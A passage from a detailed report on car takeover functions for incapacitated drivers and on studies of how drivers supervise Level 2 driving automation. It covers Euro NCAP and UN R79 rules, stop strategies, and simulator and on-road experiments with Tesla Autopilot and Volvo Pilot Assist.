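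Euro NCAP calls the stop an Emergency Function. It must slow the car to a standstill or to below 10 km/h while keeping it in lane and at a distance from traffic ahead. The car may stop in its original lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area. The intervention must begin within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning phase, and early enough for adaptive cruise control and lane centring to be working together.

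### Systems that need lane centring to be on already

Some takeover functions avoid the steering problem by working only when the car is already steering itself. Toyota's function requires Lane Tracing Assist, its lane-centring system, to be on and the car to be travelling at about 50 km/h or more. Switching off the cruise control also cancels the function.

| Manufacturer | What leads to a stop | Must lane centring or cruise control be on already? |
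|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Ignored hands-off warnings | Yes |
| Kia | Ignored hands-off or look-ahead warnings | The function works through cruise control and Highway Driving Assist |
| Volvo Cars | Ignored attention or hands-off warnings | The manual lists no such condition |
| Škoda | No steering or other activity | The short description does not specify |

Requiring lane centring to be on already makes the engineering much easier, because the car stays in its lane while the system sounds buzzers for up to half a minute. Otherwise, the car may leave the road before a hands-off warning ends, so the system would need to detect the problem faster and start the steering support by itself. Audi did this for speeds above 40 mph.

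A system like Toyota's may not help a driver who faints while steering with lane centring off, as on an ordinary drive through town or along a country road. Such a system would also seem to fall short of the Emergency Function, since Euro NCAP expects a response to unresponsive drivers from 20 km/h upwards, whether or not the driver has switched on any assistance.

A takeover system's benefit can be much smaller if it works only while lane centring is on. In the earlier illustration, incapacitation caused five crashes per billion km, and a system that caught 80% of cases prevented four of them. If drivers use lane centring for 30% of their distance and are equally likely to become incapacitated on any kilometre, the same system catches only 24% of cases and prevents 1.2 crashes. Crashes from false stops also fall, from 1 to 0.3, so the net gain is 0.9 crashes instead of 3. The true loss may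 be smaller, because people use lane centring mostly on long, fast, monotonous roads, where drivers are more likely to fall asleep and an uncontrolled car does more damage.

Because of this requirement, Toyota's function protects a driver who suddenly falls ill only if they are using a supervised driving system. Toyota says it did not design the function to support people who drive while drowsy, unwell or inattentive.

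### Straight-line stop, stop in lane or move to the shoulder

MLIT distinguishes three ways for the vehicle to stop:

| Type | Steering | Where the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line stop | None | Wherever its path takes it |
| Stop in lane | Keeps the vehicle in its lane | In the lane |
| Move to the shoulder | Keeps the lane, then changes lanes and pulls over where possible | At the roadside |

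A straight-line stop needs only the brakes, so it is the easiest to add to an existing vehicle, but it gives little protection at speed. A car braking at 2.5 metres per second squared from 100 km/h, with a heading error of half a degree, drifts about 1.3 metres sideways over the 154 metres it takes to stop. That puts it across the lane line even if it started in the middle of the lane. On a bend it may leave the road. Steering to stay in the lane while stopping solves this as long as the camera can see the lane markings. Moving to the shoulder also requires sensors that cover the sides and rear, and a way to find a suitable place to stop.

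The Japanese guidelines followed the same order of difficulty. The ministry published the basic version in March 2016 and a version for pulling over on expressways in March 2018. The version for pulling over on ordinary roads followed in August 2019 and also had to cover junctions. The vehicle stops before a junction if it can; otherwise it stops braking, clears the junction and stops promptly on the other side.

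On ordinary roads, the vehicle must stop within 150 metres and 60 seconds of the start of the intervention. At normal speeds, the distance is the stricter limit. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes evenly over 150 metres stops in 18 seconds, with a deceleration of only about 0.9 metres per second squared. The 60-second limit therefore matters mainly when the vehicle is moving slowly while searching for a place to stop.

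Standards for automated vehicles use similar categories. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers the straight stop and the stop in lane, both types of minimal risk manoeuvre, in which a vehicle that cannot continue its trip stops itself. A draft second part covers stopping on the shoulder.

### The danger of a car stopped in a live lane

Stopping in a live lane protects the driver from one kind of crash but exposes everyone nearby to the risk of a collision with the stopped car. A supervised driving system may fail to recognise a stationary car on a motorway. The system in the car directly behind will probably have tracked it as a moving vehicle while it slowed down, but those in cars that arrive a minute later will not have.

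Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that "minimal risk" means only the least risk available in the situation, which may still be too high. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called minimal-risk. They cite an earlier simulation by several members of the same team, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking this way was unsafe under their assumptions.

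Both papers are about vehicles that drive themselves or have a remote driver. If such a vehicle stops because it loses its connection, there may have been a safer way to continue. When a driver is unconscious and the car has no system that can complete the journey, a controlled stop in the lane is almost certainly better than the realistic alternative, which is to carry on with nobody in control. The objection is much stronger against false interventions, which endanger a healthy driver for no reason. It also counts against a system that stops in the lane when it could have reached an empty shoulder.

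The danger also depends on how hard the car brakes. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, consider full braking the safest choice at low speed on dry city streets, but not on a wet road or on a highway with traffic close behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of about 63 metres to avoid hitting it, more than the usual two-second gap of 56 metres. If the car in front brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, about 5 metres is enough.

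With gentle braking, the car travels further without a driver, but this is acceptable on a motorway if lane centring and cruise control are working. The prototype that Beyerer and colleagues built chooses between gentle and hard braking according to the situation. It predicts where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds and updates its planned braking force at least four times a second. They designed it for a complete electrical failure, in which the car loses its sensors and can only carry out the last plan. A takeover system has an easier task because the car's sensors still work when the driver is incapacitated.

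Reaching the shoulder takes the car out of the path of most traffic, which is a strong argument for the more complicated system. But crossing two lanes of fast traffic with an unconscious driver is also risky, and many roads have no shoulder. The shoulder is also not a safe place to wait, and Toyota advises passengers to tend to the driver as necessary and move somewhere safe, such as behind a guardrail. The Japanese guidelines probably have the best policy, which is to pull over where possible and otherwise stop in the lane.

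Kröger and Brettin also discuss what happens after the stop, which regulations mostly leave open. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that whether a stopped position is acceptable depends on how often vehicles end up there, how dangerous it is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. The manuals rely on people in the car to resolve it. Volvo Cars asks drivers who recover to move the vehicle to a safe place, but a driver who is alone and still unconscious cannot do so.

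An automatic emergency call would bring medical help to the driver and get the car out of the lane sooner. Unlocking the doors would let rescuers in without breaking a window. Toyota's description of the final phase includes neither feature, and Euro NCAP's definition of the Emergency Function does not require them. Both would be simple to add compared with the steering and braking, so it is odd that they are not standard.

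### When a confused or convulsing driver overrides the system

Healthy drivers need an easy way to cancel a false intervention. Toyota's system cancels the stop if the driver holds the steering wheel, presses the brake or accelerator, or operates the parking brake, hazard switch or indicator. Volvo Cars lets drivers override its system by steering, braking or accelerating, which it takes as signs that they are attentive again.

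During a seizure, the driver's hands may clench on the wheel or a leg may stiffen on the accelerator, and the system may treat either movement as a sign of recovery. A confused or convulsing driver can therefore override these systems by accident. Overriding steering assistance takes little force. For supervised driving systems, UN Regulation No 171, as published on EUR-Lex, limits the steering effort needed to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

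An accidental override in Toyota's system could prevent a second attempt to stop the car for an unconscious driver. Once the car has entered the third phase, lane centring stays unavailable until somebody restarts the engine, even if the driver cancels the stop, and the takeover function works only with lane centring on. A single twitch by the driver at that point could cause such an override, as could a passenger pressing the hazard switch to warn the traffic behind.

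Designers could require better evidence of recovery, such as eyes on the road together with a few seconds of purposeful steering. Euro NCAP already uses similar logic for impaired drivers. If a car makes its emergency braking more sensitive because the driver is drowsy, the driver cannot manually undo the change, which lasts until the journey ends or monitoring shows that the driver has recovered. For an unresponsive driver, however, the intervention ends with a "driver response", which the protocol does not define further. A stricter test would mean that a healthy driver took longer to regain control after a false stop, perhaps with a lorry approaching from behind.

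Confusion may also prevent the system from acting at all. A driver with dangerously low blood sugar can drive badly with both eyes open and both hands on the wheel, and none of the triggers the four manufacturers describe would clearly apply. A passenger who can press a button may be the best available means of detecting the problem.

### UN Regulation No 79

A takeover system needs legal approval to steer. UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment, includes rules for what the UN calls the Risk Mitigation Function, its name for a takeover function. According to *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the function steers only for a limited time and aims to stop the vehicle within a "target stop area".

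The rule began in November 2019, when the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed letting cars change lanes in an emergency and stop somewhere with a low risk of collision, such as the hard shoulder (GlobalAutoRegs, 2019). Japan sent its own guidelines to the UN task force on driver assistance in February 2021, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists them among the group's documents under names such as "Pull-over Type".

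GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) reproduces the minutes of the debate, in which OICA said that existing safety systems could no longer obtain approval under a newer version of the regulation. Germany's expert said that approval authorities had been treating systems without lane changes as "corrective steering", a category not really intended for them. She could support the function without lane changes but questioned whether to allow lane changes for every type of vehicle and road. She also asked about pedestrians.

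Norway's expert asked about known risks. OICA replied that there is always some risk, but that it knew of no critical situation or crash that these systems had caused, and of no police report suggesting one. This is mildly reassuring at best, because OICA represents the companies that sell the systems, few of their cars would ever have made an emergency stop, and a police officer at a rear-end collision might not find out why the car in front had stopped.

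The proposal passed in June 2021 with 7 votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions, and came into force on 7 January 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The website's summary says the function responds to incapacitation while the car's automatic steering is in use. Toyota's system fits that description, but such a function does little for drivers who steer unaided.

Regulators are still settling when an intervention begins. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) reports that France raised the matter after a case in market surveillance, the checking of vehicles already on sale. Under the solution the UN working party adopted in September 2026, the signal that switches on the hazard lights marks the start of the intervention, and it may come no earlier than five seconds after the warning. The amendment goes to a vote in March 2027. Euro NCAP wants the intervention to start no later than five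 seconds after the distinct warning phase begins, so if both rules applied to the same warning, the car would have to act almost exactly five seconds after it. A manufacturer could have more flexibility by giving an earlier, milder warning to satisfy the UN rule and starting the distinct one later.

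## Experiments on drivers who supervise automation

Drivers who supervise automation seem to notice hazards about as early as people driving by hand, but they act later. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. Each completed four urban drives of about nine minutes at 30 mph, by day and after dark, with and without a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it, and half of these events became hazards. The researchers told all the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to these events.

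Eye tracking showed that supervising drivers and people driving by hand first looked at hazards at about the same time. But when a pedestrian crossed from the left, people driving by hand began to brake or steer 0.6 seconds before the hazard developed, on average, and supervising drivers 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres during that one-second delay. The delay was about the same for the turning car and 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right. People driving by hand were also more likely to react to pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb, whereas supervising drivers tended to wait until the danger was obvious.

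Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond despite the instructions, or needed extra time to get their hands back on the wheel. The set-up may also have contributed, because participants had to keep the system on as much as possible and touching the brake switched it off. This gave them a reason not to brake as a precaution that manual drivers did not have. Owners who dislike switching their system off might hesitate to brake for the same reason.

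Drivers may not notice that they are reacting late. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres in automated and non-automated modes. Under automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to both predictable and unexpected hazards.

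### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars found a more extreme form of this delay in three test-track experiments with 106 of the company's employees (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Participants supervised a car that followed another car for 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

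The first experiment had 30 participants and no reminders to pay attention. The researchers described the vehicle as a self-driving car but asked people to supervise it. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed, but only one person had started to steer by then.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the object. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 60 of them had also taken a half-hour course on the system's limitations. The course included a video about an obstacle that the system would not detect.

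| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Course, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Course, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders improved attention. Shortly before the object came into full view, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Most of those who crashed after taking the course said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and one driver in the experiments said they did nothing "because I trusted the car". Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the crash, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

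This result matters because a driver can watch the road and still not be ready to act. The driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not deal with it, and then brake or steer in time. A camera can check whether the driver is looking, but not what the driver expects the car to do. A milder version of the same pattern appeared in the Leeds experiment eight years later, again among people who had been told that the system would not help them.

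Looking away still made a crash more likely. After the course, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with about 7% of those who avoided the object. All five drivers who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment watched the road throughout those five seconds, so they are the clearest examples of drivers who crashed without looking away.

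The 28% is not an estimate of how often supervisors fail on real roads, partly because the researchers chose a hard failure, with the object hidden until late. It is far above the 1 in 20 at which supervised driving became more dangerous than manual driving in the earlier illustration, but the 1 in 20 was an average over easy and hard failures. No group drove manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the object without automation. Some participants also assumed that a collision on a test track would be harmless.

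Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to correct drivers' expectations with a display on the windscreen. It put boxes around the objects that the car had detected, drew the car's planned path, or did both. When the simulated car missed a hazard, the box was absent or the path ran straight through the hazard. Among 48 drivers, the boxes improved awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased trust most. Greater awareness was associated with better responses to failures. The boxes are therefore more promising than the path, because the Volvo drivers who crashed already had plenty of trust. But drivers have to notice when a box is missing, which may be difficult after months of seeing every box appear.

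### Hands on the wheel

Holding the wheel made no clear difference in the Volvo experiments, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group were holding it at the time. But Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?*, found a large benefit from holding it during a silent failure, in which the system stops working properly but doesn't detect the fault and so gives no warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted over the lane line.

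Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, also found a benefit from keeping a hand on the wheel, at least at first. Students supervised a simulated car while doing a memory task on a laptop. When the car failed to detect a fallen tree, 10 of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on it. A minute later the car failed to detect a stalled motorcycle, and two students in each group did nothing.

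Part of the disagreement may come from the type of failure. A driver can feel a steering fault through the wheel, but can't feel that the car has failed to detect a garbage bag. That doesn't explain the fallen tree, though. Another possible explanation is that holding the wheel mainly helps distracted people, such as the students, by reminding them that they are still driving. The Volvo drivers were already watching the road, so holding the wheel may not have helped them much.

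### Attention over a longer drive

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found that over 40 minutes of simulated Level 2 driving, people became less likely to detect hazards that the car would miss, and slower to respond to those they did detect.

The team's follow-up tested whether a harder monitoring task worsened performance. Sixty students supervised a car for 40 minutes on a foggy, straight rural road at 60 mph. A stopped car appeared at a junction every two or every four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second. About 5% of these cars stuck out 38 cm into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. Detection dropped after the first ten minutes and then changed little. Participants also detected a smaller share when the cars appeared more often or when the side the next car would be on was unpredictable.

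The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads drivers rather than boring them. The experiment supports this for a demanding task, but participants at the faster rate had to judge 1,200 cars in 40 minutes, which is more like inspecting parts on a conveyor belt than supervising a car on a quiet motorway. If overload were the whole explanation, performance should also have declined more steeply in the harder conditions. The decline did seem steeper, but the difference was not statistically significant.

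People also get tired when driving manually, so Greenlee's team later compared manual and Level 2 driving, using a similar button-pressing task that Eddine et al. (2024) describe. According to Lee and colleagues, detection did not differ significantly overall between the two, but it declined more over time with Level 2. This suggests that automation worsens a decline in attention that also occurs in manual driving.

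Biondi, Lohani and colleagues studied the question on a real road in 2018, in *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*. Twenty-two people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a Tesla Model S along 63 miles of interstate in Utah, with Autopilot in one direction and by hand in the other. Every five minutes a device on the arm vibrated and the driver pressed a switch. Responses took 1.07 seconds with Autopilot and 0.88 seconds without it, and a car at 80 mph travels about 7 metres in the extra time. Drivers' heart rates were also lower on average with Autopilot, at 72 beats a minute against 75, and varied more, which is consistent with drivers being more relaxed.

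Recording problems limited the heart-rate results to 12 of the drivers, and being relaxed doesn't necessarily make a driver dangerous. The slower responses are more worrying, although pressing a switch is much simpler than recognising a hazard. Drivers reported no more mind-wandering with Autopilot than without it, even though video showed some of them yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open. As in the Macquarie experiment, drivers' reports were a poor guide to their alertness.

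### How long it takes to resume control

Published times for resuming control range from about a second to 20 seconds, partly because researchers measure different things. When the automation fails without warning and the simulated car plainly needs steering, drivers often respond within one or two seconds, but their steering takes longer to settle. Understanding the traffic takes longer still, about 7 seconds for people who have been looking elsewhere, according to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020).

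The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) covers a different task, in which the car drives itself and prompts the person to resume control. In two British simulators, 97 people read, ate, drank, did puzzles or used a phone until an alarm sounded. The researchers asked them to resume control as soon as they felt ready and safe to do so.

| Source | Situation | What counts as "ready" | Time |
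|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | Silent failure under supervision | First steering input | 3.7 s hands-on, 8.5 s hands-off |
| Lu and colleagues | Driver has been looking elsewhere | Awareness of the traffic situation | About 7 s |
| Department for Transport, earlier studies | Car asks for help | Enough awareness to drive safely | 3 to 20 s |
| Department for Transport, own experiment | Car asks for help | Using the wheel or pedals, or saying "Ready to drive" | Over 10 s for some |

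A short response time can be misleading because some of the fastest responses came from people who were hardly ready to drive. People using a phone often resumed control quickly because they kept using it while starting to drive. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after the alarm, so they could have both hands on the wheel without knowing whether the next lane was free.

In the opening example, the driver approaching a broken-down car at 70 mph must start braking by the time it is three seconds away. If the driver took seven seconds to understand the traffic, their own car would travel about 220 metres in that time. A supervising driver therefore cannot look away and rely on rebuilding that understanding once the danger appears.

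### Frequent hazards and little danger

Hazards occur far more often in experiments than in ordinary driving. Cabrall and colleagues staged two obstacles in under three minutes, and the number of hands-off drivers who did nothing fell from ten at the first to two at the second. Few owners will experience a second failure so soon after the first. Participants are probably also more alert than ordinary drivers, both because hazards are frequent and because they know a researcher is watching from the back seat.

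However, one failure does not always prepare drivers for the next. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and five later hit the bag.

Other features of experiments probably make people less careful. A simulated collision hurts nobody, and a participant on a test track may assume that the researchers will prevent anything serious. However, most participants have little experience with the system, and Bailey's work on aviation tasks suggests that monitoring gets worse with experience, so they may monitor better than experienced drivers would. It is hard to say which of these opposing biases is larger. Differences between groups that faced the same artificial hazard are therefore more trustworthy than the raw percentages of participants who crashed.

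### When the machine intervenes

Cabrall and colleagues also tested backup conditions, which are closer to the takeover design. A person drove by hand, and the machine took control if the driver looked away for too long. In one version, it took control only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. These conditions are broader than a strict takeover system because they respond to distraction rather than incapacity, but they allow a direct comparison between a machine that backs up a human driver and a human who supervises a machine.

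Drivers who supervised the automation were visually distracted 75% of the time. Those who drove themselves with automation as a backup were distracted 54% of the time, almost the same as drivers with no automation. Supervising drivers did nothing about 31% of the obstacles, while drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3%. These results suggest that people stay more involved when they do the driving.

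Drivers with the backup system hit 45 of 102 obstacles, while drivers with no automation hit none of 24. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control, and another 18 involved faults in the experimental system. The researchers attribute both problems to the prototype rather than the idea, which is fair for the faults. But any backup design is seriously dangerous if it keeps control while an alert driver tries to steer away, especially if, like this one, it cannot detect the obstacle.

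A backup that activated when the driver was distracted did 56% of the driving. When it also required a road hazard, its share fell to 17%, and drivers who could see when it was active were more satisfied with this version. A takeover system that waits for strong evidence of incapacity would intervene far less often still.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, looked more closely at what happens when the driver and the automation steer against each other. Forty-eight people drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h that they could not change. When a pedestrian, deer or vehicle blocked the lane about one second ahead, the automation steered around it. In one group, the driver's steering had no effect during the manoeuvre. Drivers in the other two groups could steer against the automation, which steered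 strongly in one group and with about a third of that strength in the other. At the end, each driver met one fault, in which the automation either failed to steer around an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic for no reason.

| Design | Collisions when the machine worked | When it failed to act | When it steered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's steering ignored | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
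| Strong machine steering | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak machine steering | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Startled drivers tend to resist a sudden movement of the wheel, so they often stopped the weak system from completing a manoeuvre that would have avoided the obstacle. When the system steered wrongly, the same weakness let drivers override it. The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant, but those for false steering were, even with only eight drivers in each group.

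Compared with weak steering, strong steering prevented collisions in about 18% of genuine emergencies but added them in 50% of false interventions. It is therefore safer overall only if genuine emergencies are at least about three times as common as false interventions. That ratio is rough, because one more collision among eight drivers would change it considerably.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the strength of the automation's steering with its confidence. A takeover system must yield to a healthy driver but not to a convulsing one, so its steering could be easy to override during the warnings and become firmer as evidence of incapacity builds up. The participants were all healthy and awake, so the experiment did not measure how much force an unconscious person leaning on the wheel would apply.

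After the automatic stop in the first Volvo experiment, the researchers asked the participant who had been asleep to press the brake, and that person pressed the accelerator by mistake. Two of the six people who had steered during the stop did not know they had. Pressing the accelerator or steering cancels a stop in Toyota's takeover system, so these few cases suggest that a driver who has just woken up could cancel one without meaning to.

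Researchers seem to have paid less attention to the traffic behind the car. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* used false emergency braking in a simulator to study the driver inside the braking car. A useful test of takeover systems would put participants in the following car and vary how hard the car ahead brakes, when its hazard lights come on and whether it stops in the lane or on the shoulder.

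## Observation of drivers using Autopilot and similar systems on public roads

Researchers can also put cameras in ordinary cars and let people drive them for weeks. Much of this evidence comes from one programme at MIT, and *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes its methods. Nobody stages hazards, so they occur only as often as in normal traffic, and drivers know that a crash would be real. Serious hazards are too rare to count, so researchers mostly measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands.

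### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. After half an hour of instruction and an hour of practice on the road, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39.

Autopilot in these cars judged attention with a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. If the sensor registered no force for a while, the system usually went through these stages:

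1. A silent reminder appeared on the central display, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. It lasted up to about 15 seconds.
2. The icon turned red and a tone sounded, then two tones.
3. The tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot refused to work for the rest of the drive (a lockout).

Drivers could end the reminders by nudging the wheel, rolling a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

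In 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage, after three seconds on average. Sixteen of the 72 led to a lockout. One driver had 12 lockouts, another had two, two had one each, and the other ten had none. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, in two cases after two seconds.

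| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, silent reminders were 26% more frequent than in the first, and escalated ones were 64% less frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the sequence of reminders worked and did other things in the time before it became unpleasant.

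The video supports this. The researchers coded what drivers did during each reminder and in the ten seconds before and after it. Around silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger, rose by 9 points.

The change in where drivers looked is less clear. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the central display fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road hardly changed. The Model 3 shows its speed and all other information on that display, so probably only some of the glances that drivers stopped making at it were useful.

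Because the researchers analysed only the periods around reminders, they cannot say how distraction changed over whole trips. They also had no usable glance data for 11 of the 16 lockouts, because of problems such as darkness and sunglasses. The participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, so some of the changes may have come from growing familiarity with the car.

### What a reminder teaches

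Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of about half the silent reminders, and in eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the video showed their hands. The sensor does not detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it.

Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1 and 43% in week 4. Most early reminders therefore went to drivers who were holding the wheel too still, while most later ones went to drivers who had let go.

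Throughout the month, drivers took just under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel. But by week 4 they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, commented on the results in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). He said that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

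A driver can satisfy the steering sensor just by noticing the reminder and moving the wheel. Supervising the car requires knowing where the other vehicles are and what the system might get wrong, which the sensor can't detect. The same problem arose with Bainbridge's plant operators, who wrote down instrument readings without taking them in.

The reminders did little to interrupt other activities. Drivers spent 26% of the ten seconds before a silent reminder on something unrelated to driving, and 23% of the ten seconds after it. They looked at the road 56% of the time during the reminder, down from 77% before it, because they turned to the display to see what they had to do.

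Hands on the wheel are also a poor guide to where a driver is looking. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found no relation between hand position and gaze among Autopilot drivers. Some of the drivers mostly kept their hands on the wheel, and the others mostly kept them off.

Still, Mueller and colleagues find their results somewhat encouraging, because drivers adapted within about a week and lockouts became rare even for the driver who had the most. If people learn this quickly to meet a sensor's requirements, a sensor that measured something closer to attention should produce better habits. The team suggests that reminders could start earlier, escalate faster and depend on how often the driver has already triggered them. Eye-tracking cameras are an obvious improvement, although some drivers on Volvo's test track were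 looking straight at the road when they hit an obstacle.

It is hard to say whether the drivers became more dangerous over the month, since they had more lapses but probably shorter ones. Suppose that an obstacle is visible for three seconds before it is too late to act, and that a driver misses it only by looking away for all three. A single 20-second lapse then leaves 17 seconds in which an obstacle could appear and go unseen. Four lapses of five seconds add up to the same time looking away but leave only eight such seconds. With eight lapses of five seconds the figure is 16, and nearly all the benefit of shorter lapses has gone. (This ignores the time a driver needs to understand the scene after looking up, which makes frequent short lapses worse.)

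### Volvo's Pilot Assist

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar month-long study for IIHS and MIT, in which 29 people around Boston drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the project. The 2017 update kept lane centring working in more places, and the 2018 update made hands-off warnings more urgent.

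The researchers measured the share of driving time spent on distracting tasks that use the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. They counted only driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

| When people drove | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
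| Before both updates (10 people) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 people) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 people) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Among the 20 people who drove before the 2018 update, distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first and second halves of the month. The nine who drove after the update were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

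IIHS's announcement that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it is true of the second half of the month, but not of the month as a whole. When the two halves are weighted by driving time, the people who drove before the 2018 update were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist. Without it, the figure was about 14% for those who drove before both updates and 12% for those who drove between them. Only the last nine people were clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist over the whole month, at 32% compared with 17% without it.

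The amounts of driving are also very small. The ten people who drove between the updates used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the second half of the month. They were distracted for about nine of those minutes, nearly all spent on tasks such as eating and grooming, and one person eating a single meal could account for much of that time.

The last nine drivers provided far more data, but they differed from the others in several ways. Reagan and colleagues recruited them because they drove a lot on motorways, and their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas the earlier training had emphasised its limits. These differences make it impossible to tell why they were more distracted, though the more urgent warnings evidently did not prevent it. The researchers suggest that people may relax sooner if they often drive on roads where the system works well.

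These nine people kept at least one hand on the wheel for 98% of their time with Pilot Assist, so most of their distraction was within the system's rules. This is stronger evidence against steering sensors than the Tesla results, because these drivers did not need to trick the sensor.

The earlier paper *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported that drivers became less attentive as they got used to Pilot Assist. Its ten drivers are the same ten who drove before both updates, so the two papers are not independent evidence. With adaptive cruise control alone, the drivers were no more disengaged than when driving by hand, which suggests that the disengagement comes from automated steering.

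IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) publicized the early results. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video and corrected the figures. After a month, the ten drivers were more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. Hands-off time with Pilot Assist remained low in the later analysis, rising from 0.5% to 6.2%, or less than four minutes per hour.

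### Where Autopilot drivers look

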